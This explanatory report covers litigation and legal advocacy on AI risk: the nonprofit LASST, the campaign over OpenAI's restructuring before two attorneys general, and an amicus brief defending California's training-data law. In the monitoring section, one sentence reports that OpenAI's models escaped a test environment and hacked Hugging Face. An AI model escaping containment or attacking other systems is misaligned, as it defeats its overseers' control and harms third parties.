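# Public interest litigation and legal advocacy as a career in AI risk governance

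## The legal routes open to advocates, and what LASST is

Public interest litigation uses lawsuits to change a rule or an industry's conduct, beyond the result for one client. American lawyers also call it impact litigation. Civil rights lawyers used it against segregated schools in the first half of the twentieth century, and environmental groups began using it against polluters around 1970. In the past few years, a small number of US lawyers have tried it against AI companies. Some represent people whom a chatbot has allegedly harmed. Others worry mainly about possible future catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon, or one that its own developers can't control. Work to prevent such catastrophes is part of AI risk governance, the broader effort to set rules for and oversee the most powerful systems.

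A lawyer at a nonprofit can't order an AI company to do anything, but she can bring it before someone who can, usually a judge or a state official. She can also publicize information the company would rather not discuss.

### Five routes to an AI company

The most direct route is to sue, and the first obstacle is standing, the legal right to bring a claim. In US federal courts a plaintiff has standing only if she has suffered a concrete injury (or is about to), the defendant caused it, and a court order could remedy it. A mother whose child died after months of talking to a chatbot can meet that test, but someone who fears that next year's model will help start a pandemic almost certainly can't, because the injury is speculative and she shares the fear with everyone else. So a lawyer concerned about catastrophe has to find a client with a present-day injury whose case raises a legal question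 that also matters for catastrophic risk. The alternative is to sue in state court, since states set their own standing rules and some are looser.

If the case goes ahead, the plaintiff can win damages or an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. Trials tend to come years after filing, while AI companies release new models every few months. A plaintiff who can't wait that long therefore asks for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is undecided. Judges grant these sparingly. The plaintiff must show that she will probably win and that, without the injunction, she will probably suffer harm that no later payment could repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The main expense is lawyers' time. Plaintiffs' firms will often cover it in exchange for a share of the damages, but if the plaintiff asks only that a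 company test its models better, there are no damages to share, so a donor has to pay.

An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, is far cheaper. Someone outside the case files it to help the court decide. The filer doesn't need standing, only the consent of the parties or the court's permission, but has almost no control over the case. She can't call witnesses, appeal, or stop the parties from settling before the court rules, and the judge is free to ignore her brief.

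A state's attorney general, its chief law officer, supervises the charities there, which gives advocates a legal route when an AI developer is a charity or is controlled by one. A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Although the public is supposed to benefit, it generally has no standing to sue when a charity strays from its purpose. The attorney general does have standing, and can demand documents and go to court. She can also tell a charity that she will oppose a transaction unless the terms change, which may produce a binding agreement without a trial. Anyone may write to ask her to act, but she doesn't have to answer, and courts will rarely second-guess a decision not to act.

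Some AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where such companies are usually incorporated, only shareholders, not outsiders, can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Those suing must generally own at least 2% of the shares between them, though in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. A company can also give up its PBC status. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small US nonprofit, went through the corporate filings of Elon Musk's xAI and discovered that it had done so. According to LASST, xAI had told at least one court and the public that it was still a PBC.

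Advocates can obtain and publish records, as LASST did there, without a client or a lawsuit. State registries sell corporate filings to anyone for a small fee. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and similar state laws let anyone request documents from government agencies, and if an agency refuses, the requester can ask a court to order their release. For a private company, these laws cover only what it has sent to an agency or what officials have written about it, and agencies may withhold trade secrets.

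Much of the information that matters for safety therefore stays with the companies and their employees. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, argues for protecting whistleblowers because often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said publicly that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation had kept them from raising safety concerns. A lawyer who represents such an employee can tell her, in confidence, what she may lawfully disclose and to whom, and can fight for her job or back pay if the company punishes her. But the lawyer owes loyalty to the client, not the cause, and has to advise silence if that is best for her, however much the public would gain from hearing her.

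Nobody seems to publish cost figures for AI cases in particular, so the amounts here are rough estimates from ordinary US practice.

| Route | Who may use it | Who decides | What it can produce | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Someone with standing | Judge or jury | Damages, injunctions, a precedent | Weeks or months for a preliminary injunction, years for a trial; a filing fee of about $400, then legal work that can pass $1 million |
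| Amicus brief | Almost anyone, with consent or permission | The judge in someone else's case | No order of its own; it may shape the ruling | Weeks of work; tens of thousands of dollars at commercial rates, little if a firm donates its time |
| Petition to an attorney general | Anyone | The attorney general, or a judge if she sues | An investigation, a suit, or binding conditions on a transaction | Months; mostly the advocates' own working time |
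| Records | Anyone | The agency, then a judge on appeal | Release of documents | FOIA sets a basic deadline of 20 working days, which agencies often miss by months; small fees unless the requester sues |
| Representing an insider | A current or former employee or contractor | The client first, then an agency or court | Lawful disclosure; reinstatement or back pay after retaliation | A few hours for advice, years for a retaliation case |

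### LASST's founder, staff and work

LASST has used most of these routes. The work described in its public profile includes advocacy, briefs and research, but no lawsuits that it has brought itself.

Tyler Whitmer, the president and chief executive of LASST, started it in 2024. Whitmer had spent more than 15 years as a commercial litigator at Quinn Emanuel, a large US firm known for trial work, as an associate and then a partner. In a biography on the funding platform Manifund, Whitmer describes taking "a hard look" at that work during the pandemic lockdown and quitting to find something more meaningful. Whitmer then became general counsel of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity in the effective altruism movement, after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Whitmer expected the job to be short and part-time, but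 it took up a full year, until December 2023.

The organisation is small and fully remote, with employees and contractors in several states. LASST's January job advertisement, *Lawyer* (2026), mentions a programs director and an operations director as well as the chief executive. Ben Rashkovich is senior counsel. He used to be a staff attorney in the Technology Enforcement Division of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*. Vivian Dong is also on the staff.

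LASST's mission is to use legal advocacy to make advances in science and technology safer, and in practice it works on advanced AI and biotechnology. It helped organise Not For Private Gain, the coalition that petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware over OpenAI's restructuring. LASST also helped the advocacy group Encode write an amicus brief on the restructuring in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Its other efforts include the defence of California's training-data disclosure law in *xAI v. Bonta* and a legal defence fund for AI whistleblowers. AIWI's *LASST*, an entry in a guide for AI insiders, describes the fund as open to applicants, but the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* lists it as inactive as of April 2026.

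LASST also does the less visible work of tracking cases on AI and biosafety to find the ones where a brief might matter. For example, it follows *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against a maker of hiring software on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The question of who is legally responsible for an automated decision will come up again with far more capable systems, and early rulings in ordinary disputes may settle it.

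LASST's biotechnology work shows most clearly how it thinks about a brief. People who had caught Covid-19, or had lost relatives to it, sued EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, in a New York state court. One of their claims was strict liability, a rule that makes anyone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, liable for the harm it causes even if they were careful. The trial judge dismissed the whole case, writing that laboratory accidents are rare and that a laboratory is an appropriate place for scientific research. In an Effective Altruism Forum article about the project, LASST explains that the problem was the opinion's wording, which later courts could take to mean that strict liability never applies to research, no matter how dangerous.

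That would matter most for private laboratories. The federal policy of May 2024 on dangerous pathogen research covered only federally funded work, and the main federal programme that applies to private labs covers only a fixed list of organisms and toxins, updated every two years. LASST concluded that the common law of liability, which judges develop case by case, was the only real legal check on a reckless private lab. So it recruited three experts, Marc Lipsitch, Alina Chan and Filippa Lentzos, to sign an amicus brief on appeal. All three had served on a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* task force on pathogen research, and the brief relied heavily on the task force's report. Quinn Emanuel, Whitmer's old firm, represented them for free. The three experts asked the appeal court to leave room for later judges to decide case by case, and LASST said explicitly that it was not trying to change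 who won.

This is a modest request, which probably makes it easier for a court to grant. Success would be very hard to measure, though, because it would mean that a judge chose not to write a particular sentence. An amicus also has no control over who brings a case or why. LASST acknowledged that politics or anti-vaccine sentiment seemed to be driving some of the Covid-origins litigation, and felt obliged to add that it is pro-vaccine.

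### Finances

Lucido's *LEGAL ADVOCATES FOR SAFE SCIENCE AND* is an extract from LASST's 2024 Form 990, the annual return that US charities file with the tax authorities. It shows revenue of $756,000 and year-end assets of $668,000. One officer received $30,000 and two received nothing. The extract lists total expenses as zero, which can't be right if the officer's pay came from LASST's own funds, so there is no reliable published figure for spending. If LASST began the year with nothing and ended it without debts, it spent about $88,000. Later returns would show much more about what the work costs, but no figures from them have turned up.

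LASST's best-documented source of money is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates grant applications for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund recommended $278,000 for LASST in 2024, equal to more than a third of LASST's revenue that year. In 2025 it recommended $100,000 plus a matching pledge of $50,000, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. In 2026 it listed $287,000 with $172,000 in matching money, and another $553,000, with Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as the funders. Without the matching money, the 2026 total is $840,000, more than LASST's entire income in its first year.

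LASST can now afford several lawyers at the $150,000 to $180,000 a year it advertised in January 2026, but it still couldn't pay for a long trial against a large AI company from its own funds. It also depends heavily on very few people. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI, the company LASST is best known for opposing. There is no sign that either man has influenced LASST's choice of targets, but an opposing lawyer would bring up their investments.

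### Related organisations

The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), the event page for Whitmer's talk at Harvard that March, calls LASST "the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of artificial intelligence". Event pages tend to repeat the speaker's biography, so the claim needs checking against similar organisations.

Tech Justice Law brings suits over harm that technology products do to their users, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's case over the death of her teenage son. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful product design, has supplied technical and policy expertise for such suits. Encode AI, which began as a youth movement, lobbies for legislation and files briefs. The Institute for Law and AI, formerly the Legal Priorities Project, produces legal research and advises policymakers.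 ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, very probably the record of the same organisation, lists revenue of $7.85 million in 2024, ten times LASST's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommended grants of $516,000 for Encode, $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology and $150,000 for LASST.

None of these four combines a focus on catastrophic risk with court work as its main activity, so the Berkman Klein Center's description is accurate in that narrow sense. The term "impact litigation" is generous, though, because LASST has mostly argued in other people's cases and before attorneys general. Tech Justice Law has taken many more AI companies to court.

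## Persuading attorneys general: the OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity and raised about $130 million from donors. By 2019 it needed far more than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the charity managed. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business itself. The charity would own some of the shares and fund work in areas such as health care and education.

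LASST and its allies campaigned against that plan. Ten months later OpenAI did restructure, but on terms quite different from those it had announced.

### Finding someone with authority

Members of the public couldn't challenge the plan in court, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware had authority because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Rob Bonta of California had it because the charity held its assets there. Attorneys general normally have little say over how a private company builds its products, but OpenAI's nonprofit board managed the business directly, so their power to police the board extended to the business.

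The December plan would have broken that chain. Advocates could therefore tell each attorney general that the plan would weaken their own office, which is probably more persuasive than a general warning about the future of humanity. Any action also had to come before the deal closed, because afterwards the attorneys general would have supervised a large grantmaking foundation with no power over the company.

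### Framing the issue in someone else's lawsuit

A federal court in California was already hearing *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, which gave him an argument for standing that the public lacked. He also owned a competitor, xAI. In a November 2025 interview for *OpenAI*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Whitmer called him "a terrible champion of the people".

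Encode, with LASST's help, nonetheless asked the court in late December 2024 to accept an amicus brief supporting Musk's request for a preliminary injunction. Encode focused on the public interest, which the judge had to consider anyway. Its argument, which could hold even if OpenAI had never wronged Musk, was that the public would lose if a nonprofit bound to put safety first gave up control of such a powerful technology, whatever the price.

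The judge refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial. On April 11, twelve former OpenAI employees offered a brief of their own. Unlike Encode, they could describe how OpenAI's leaders had talked about nonprofit control to staff, including when recruiting them. Several of the twelve also signed the petition that went to the attorneys general six days later.

### The petition and OpenAI's case

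The April letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) had more than 30 signatories, among them three Nobel laureates, ten former OpenAI employees and several professors of corporate law. Its legal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's charitable purpose is that everyone should benefit from artificial general intelligence (AGI), and building AGI is only one way to pursue it.
2. Under Delaware case law, the directors of a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance it. An action that clearly threatens the purpose is beyond the charity's legal powers, even if disinterested directors approve it.
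3. Control of a leading AI company is the nonprofit's best means of pursuing its purpose, so giving up control threatens the purpose.
4. Money can't make up for the loss, because no amount would buy the nonprofit comparable influence over AGI.

The fourth step matters most for strategy, because OpenAI could have settled a dispute about price by giving the nonprofit more shares. The coalition compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

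Much of the evidence came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2023 he told Congress that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and he listed its safeguards, including nonprofit control, capped profits and the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit. The coalition asked what had changed since then. It gave the attorneys general 13 questions to investigate and asked them to stop the planned restructuring.

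The coalition kept its argument narrow. In a footnote, it accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but it objected that OpenAI had promised something stricter. The attorneys general did not have to believe that AGI was coming, either. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the coalition asked them only to regulate OpenAI in light of what it had been founded to prepare for.

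OpenAI's case was mainly about money and staff. In a court filing that Not For Private Gain quotes, it said its structure made it hard to attract investors and skilled people, since every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares. Some investors had insisted on a right to take their money back, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. OpenAI also said the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The underlying argument is that a charity that can't afford to stay at the frontier won't have much influence over AGI, so less control over a leading company may serve the mission better than full control of one that has fallen behind.

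The coalition replied that this argument holds only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with one of its rivals, and that OpenAI's main difference from them was the structure it wanted to drop. That is a good defense of the nonprofit's control but a weaker one of the profit caps, which are hard to explain to an investor. Whitmer doubted that the old structure was holding OpenAI back much, but admitted to lacking the information to judge. In March 2026, five months after restructuring, OpenAI raised $122 billion. This fits its argument, but it had also been raising very large sums before the restructuring.

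### The follow-up letter

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Many people took this as a victory, but the coalition worked out what "control" would mean if OpenAI did only what Delaware law requires, and sent the attorneys general a second letter ten days later.

Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit could stop the release of an unsafe model. Under the new one, as Whitmer explained in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, it might only be able to elect directors and hope they stopped it. Those directors, like those of any public benefit corporation, would have a duty to weigh the mission against profit. The follow-up from Not For Private Gain (2025) points out that firing them wouldn't help much, since their successors would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice.

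So the coalition asked for specific changes. It wanted the new company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission above all other interests. It also wanted OpenAI to give the nonprofit enough contractual power to enforce this, including the power to fire directors and executives, or to set up another enforcement system at least as strong as the attorneys general's existing oversight. Specific requests are much more useful to a government lawyer than a general objection because she can copy them into a draft agreement.

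### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. Bonta set his out in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed, and Jennings set hers out in a statement of no objection. Together the two documents contain 20 commitments.

| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit board managed it directly | Nonprofit a minority shareholder | Nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them |
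| Safety decisions | Nonprofit could stop a release | PBC directors, balancing safety against profit | PBC directors may consider only the mission; a nonprofit committee can halt a release |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Reached the whole business through the nonprofit | Reached little beyond the nonprofit's grantmaking | Covers safety and security, with regular meetings and 21 days' notice of certain changes |
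| Nonprofit's financial interest | All profit above the investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No stated protection | PBC may sell it; Microsoft has rights to it until 2032 |

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its formal powers are broad, and Whitmer thought it could arguably decide for itself what counts as a safety or security issue. But in November 2025 it consisted of four part-time directors, three of whom also sat on the PBC's board. To use these powers, they would have to be willing to block products worth billions of dollars.

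The 26% stake is harder to assess. It was much larger than the rumoured figure for the December plan, and Jennings's office had hired its own financial advisers to check the terms. The warrant gives the nonprofit more shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI hadn't said how many. A fixed 26% might be a bad trade if AGI proved enormously profitable, because the old caps would have been worth most in that case. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (December 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had become the country's largest charity.

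Whitmer thought the result was clearly better than the December plan, but that it was debatable whether it improved on the old structure, because OpenAI had been acting like an ordinary technology company for years and the attorneys general hadn't obviously been supervising it. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that "it's just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been", and saw the loss of the nonprofit's exclusive claim on AGI as the worst part. Whitmer also suggested that the December plan might have been an extreme opening offer, meant to make a later compromise look like a win. There's no evidence that it was, but an advocate who measures success only against the other side's first proposal will tend to overrate the result.

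### Monitoring the agreements

Whitmer, two LASST colleagues and two people from Encode published an audit of the 20 commitments in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which gave the group a pressing reason to look closely at safety oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI compliant on five commitments, presumed compliant on eight, partially compliant on one and potentially noncompliant on three. One was uncertain, and two weren't yet due.

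"Presumed compliant" mostly means that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had complied. For example, the attorneys general are supposed to meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, but nothing about those meetings is public. Four of the five requirements that OpenAI clearly met are fairly undemanding, such as keeping its headquarters in California and leaving the OpenAI Charter on its website.

The fifth is more impressive, and the evidence for it came from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that on other occasions its requests for more data had held up a release. He said nobody had pushed back. We don't know which models these were or what worried the committee, but it can evidently delay releases. Whoever won, the trial helped the coalition by putting OpenAI's directors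 under oath about matters the company hadn't disclosed.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, even though the agreements entitle it to people and resources from the company at no cost. This was one of the three possible breaches. Another concerned the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, which the coalition doubted OpenAI had followed before the Hugging Face incident. The third concerned the independence of the PBC's directors, several of whom run companies that buy from OpenAI or have other financial ties to its business. This charge is the weakest, since the coalition conceded that OpenAI meets a narrow definition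 of independence.

OpenAI has since met one of the two outstanding commitments. The agreements gave it until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, about six weeks early. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has joined the SSC, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The coalition had asked for somebody with safety expertise, and he is highly qualified. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The critics behind OpenAI Report Card, a website that grades the company's compliance, still called the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors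 also serve on the PBC's board.

The other outstanding commitment was a public report, at least once a year, on OpenAI's progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and there's no clear sign that OpenAI has published it. The coalition had already listed what the report should contain, including the contract wording that defines "safety and security", the SSC's part in the decisions before the Hugging Face incident, and specific figures for the committee's staff and budget, which would let outsiders compare one year with the next.

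### Who can enforce them

If OpenAI breaks a commitment, either attorney general can sue. Jennings can also sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission. The coalition can't do either, so its audits serve to supply evidence to the attorneys general's busy offices.

Shareholders may also be able to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit against the directors on the company's behalf, if they believe, for example, that the PBC's directors approved a dangerous model to protect revenue. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the shareholders who sue to hold at least 2% of the shares between them, which matches what Whitmer told 80,000 Hours. In October 2025, 26% of the company was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake would be worth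 about $17 billion. Few shareholders hold that much, and those that do have the most to lose from a delayed release.

A stock-market listing would change this, because $2 million worth of shares would then be enough. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about 0.0002% of the company, which a single former employee might own. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

Shareholders who meet the threshold must normally also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, and must either ask the board to act first or show that asking would be futile. Whitmer knew of no reported derivative suit that had enforced a PBC's mission, but thought that OpenAI's certificate would help, because it requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security. That clause could also cause a dispute, since Section 367 covers suits over the directors' duty to balance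 profit against public benefit, and the clause rules out balancing on those issues. Shareholders might argue that the 2% threshold therefore doesn't apply to them, while the directors might argue that a certificate can't remove a duty the statute imposes.

### Did the campaign make a difference?

LASST says it helped influence OpenAI. Whitmer is more cautious, and told 80,000 Hours that nobody may ever know how much outside pressure mattered. The coalition had tried to act as extra staff for the attorneys general by gathering information and explaining how corporate governance affects advanced AI. Whitmer thought the coalition had also shown the attorneys general that the public would support them if they took on such a rich opponent.

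One clue Whitmer offered is that the agreements use the word "primacy", which isn't a standard legal term but does appear in the coalition's advocacy. The clue is weak because a government lawyer could easily have taken the word from OpenAI's own website. Not For Private Gain itself pointed out in May 2025 that the website had promised the "primacy of the mission above all".

The terms are better evidence. In May the coalition asked that the PBC's certificate give the mission priority and that the nonprofit be able to remove directors. The October agreements include both, though the mission takes priority only on safety and security. OpenAI's announcement on May 5, less than three weeks after the first letter, also credited discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general.

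However, Jennings was involved before the coalition wrote to her. Around the time of the December announcement, she filed an amicus brief in *Musk v. Altman* to tell the court that she was watching the restructuring. Both offices could demand internal documents that the coalition never saw, and any experienced Delaware lawyer would know that a PBC's directors have to balance profit against purpose. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had also been writing to Bonta since early 2024, and OpenAI's competitor Meta asked him that December to block the conversion.

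The coalition also lost on some of the points it cared about most. Its April letter had listed six safeguards to preserve. The attorneys general secured one of them, the Charter, largely as asked. They obtained three in part: directors' duty to the mission, the mission's priority over profit, and enforcement by public officials. They gave up the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. Whitmer attributed this partly to political pressure, including press reports that OpenAI had implicitly threatened to leave California.

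The attorneys general would probably have demanded something from OpenAI even if nobody had written to them. The coalition is more likely to have influenced the details, especially the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. An attorney general worried mainly about the charity being underpaid could have settled for giving it a larger stake, without that rule.

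## Going to court: amicus briefs and lawsuits

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now called SpaceXAI), sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, two months after he signed his agreement with OpenAI. xAI asked a federal court to stop him from enforcing AB 2013, a law that requires AI developers to describe their training data. LASST, which had spent much of 2025 urging Bonta to be tougher on OpenAI, sided with him in *xAI v. Bonta*.

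AB 2013 covers anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released in 2022 or later, whether free or paid. Since January 1, 2026, these developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, but not the data itself. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether any of it is synthetic (generated rather than collected).

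The legislature set no penalty and didn't define "high-level". In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expected the attorney general to enforce the law through California's general unfair competition statute, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries. xAI also posted one around the time it sued.

### Why LASST chose this case

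AB 2013 has some bearing on catastrophic risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it. But they might not be able to tell from a high-level summary either.

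LASST cared more about other laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) called xAI's suit the first challenge to an AI transparency law and warned that a win on free speech grounds would show companies how to attack the rest. xAI also argues that AB 2013 is too vague and that it takes trade secrets without compensation, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* judged those arguments less dangerous to other laws than the free speech claim.

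The free-speech question is mostly about how strictly a judge should review the law. American courts have several tests for this, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The trial judge |
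| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | California and LASST |

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech, but he applied the intermediate test rather than the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough for an injunction.

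According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), Bernal accepted that details of a dataset could in principle qualify as trade secrets, but found xAI's account too abstract. Describing a secret more precisely increases the risk of revealing it, but courts can seal such evidence, and xAI could later submit more.

California won, but partly because xAI hadn't proved enough yet, so the ruling gives little protection to the next transparency law. When xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, LASST asked the court to uphold Bernal's decision and also to say that *Zauderer* is the right test. Bonta mainly needs to win, while an amicus can care just as much about the court's reasons.

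### Putting the brief together

The federal rules give an amicus seven days to file after the side it supports, and half the length allowed for a party's main brief. California filed on July 15 and LASST on July 22, so LASST must have done most of its drafting before it saw California's final text. It had about ten weeks to respond to xAI's opening brief, which was available from mid-May. All the parties consented, so LASST didn't need the court's permission. It also had to disclose whether a party's lawyers had written any of the brief or an outsider had paid for it, and it declared that neither had happened. Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow, a Los Angeles firm, was co-counsel with Ben Rashkovich.

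Eighteen organisations and ten individuals co-signed the brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026). Several of the individuals are law professors who work on free speech and technology, including Lawrence Lessig of Harvard and Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado, whose work the Ninth Circuit has cited. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did Encode, several child-safety groups and a voice actors' association. This range of signers shows a judge that support for the law extends well beyond people worried about AI catastrophe.

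It's less clear how much the signatories added to the text. The technical evidence is uneven, with medical journals and a Stanford study cited alongside explainer pages from IBM and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Russell could have explained how training data shapes a model's behaviour much better than those pages do.

### The argument for AB 2013

LASST first argues that the summaries are commercial speech. The Supreme Court usually defines this as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, which fits an advertisement but not a list of datasets. LASST argues that courts developed this definition for companies that choose to speak. For compelled disclosures, it relies on *Stolfi*, a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report how they set certain prices. The court treated those reports as commercial speech because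 they gave buyers information about products on the market. LASST compares training-data summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing.

LASST then has to address *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case that Musk's social media company won. California had required platforms to report whether and how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech. The Ninth Circuit held that this forced them to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. LASST answers that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts and lets them describe those facts in their own words.

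The next step is to choose the legal test. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that a losing client might still owe court costs. xAI reads the case as covering only misleading advertisements. Ninth Circuit precedent contradicts this reading, because in 2019 the court applied *Zauderer* to a Berkeley rule about mobile phone safety notices that had nothing to do with deception.

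Finally, LASST argues that AB 2013 passes. Its best examples involve business customers. A hospital needs to know whether a model's training data could put it in breach of medical privacy law, and a financial adviser may be liable if a model was trained on inside information. LASST also responds to xAI's complaint that California is policing political bias. It explains that "bias" in machine learning often means unrepresentative data, as when a traffic model trained on weekday commutes predicts weekend traffic poorly. On the law's burden, LASST notes that xAI had already published a summary and remained in business, with a recent valuation of $250 billion.

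LASST's brief did not mention catastrophic risk and left the trade-secret claim to California. Both omissions seem sensible, since the judges have to decide whether this law is constitutional, and a digression on superintelligence would have made the whole brief easier to dismiss.

### The argument against it

xAI had already put its position to the Supreme Court. In March 2026 it filed an amicus brief of its own, supporting the drug manufacturers' request for review of *Stolfi*. The constitutional right to speak includes a right to stay silent, xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues, and this covers facts as well as opinions. A company that advertises has chosen to speak, so the state may make it add whatever keeps the advertisement honest. A company that says nothing about its training data hasn't misled anyone.

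xAI also complains that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. Shoppers might like to know how Hermès decides who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or whether a carmaker privately thinks a rival's SUV is better. If speech is commercial whenever it would help buyers, and helping buyers is also a good enough reason to compel it, then the state passes both parts of the test with the same fact. This is a serious objection. LASST offers a partial answer, because *Zauderer* excludes opinions and controversial statements, which would protect the carmaker. It offers much less to a company that wants to keep a purely factual secret.

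xAI's trade-secret claim relies on the Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Trade secrets are valuable because they are secret, so xAI argues that forced publication destroys them. In its appeal, it added that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Sokhansanj thought it might help xAI that AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, since a company that built a model before the law existed could reasonably have expected its methods to stay private. But xAI still has to identify a secret that the law would make it reveal, and its competitors' vague summaries suggest that a developer can comply without revealing much.

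### Where the appeal stands

LASST relied heavily on *Stolfi* and wrongly said in a footnote that a "stay application" in that case was pending at the Supreme Court under the number 25A806. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026), shows that 25A806 was only a request for more time, which Justice Elena Kagan had granted in January. The manufacturers filed their petition for review in February.

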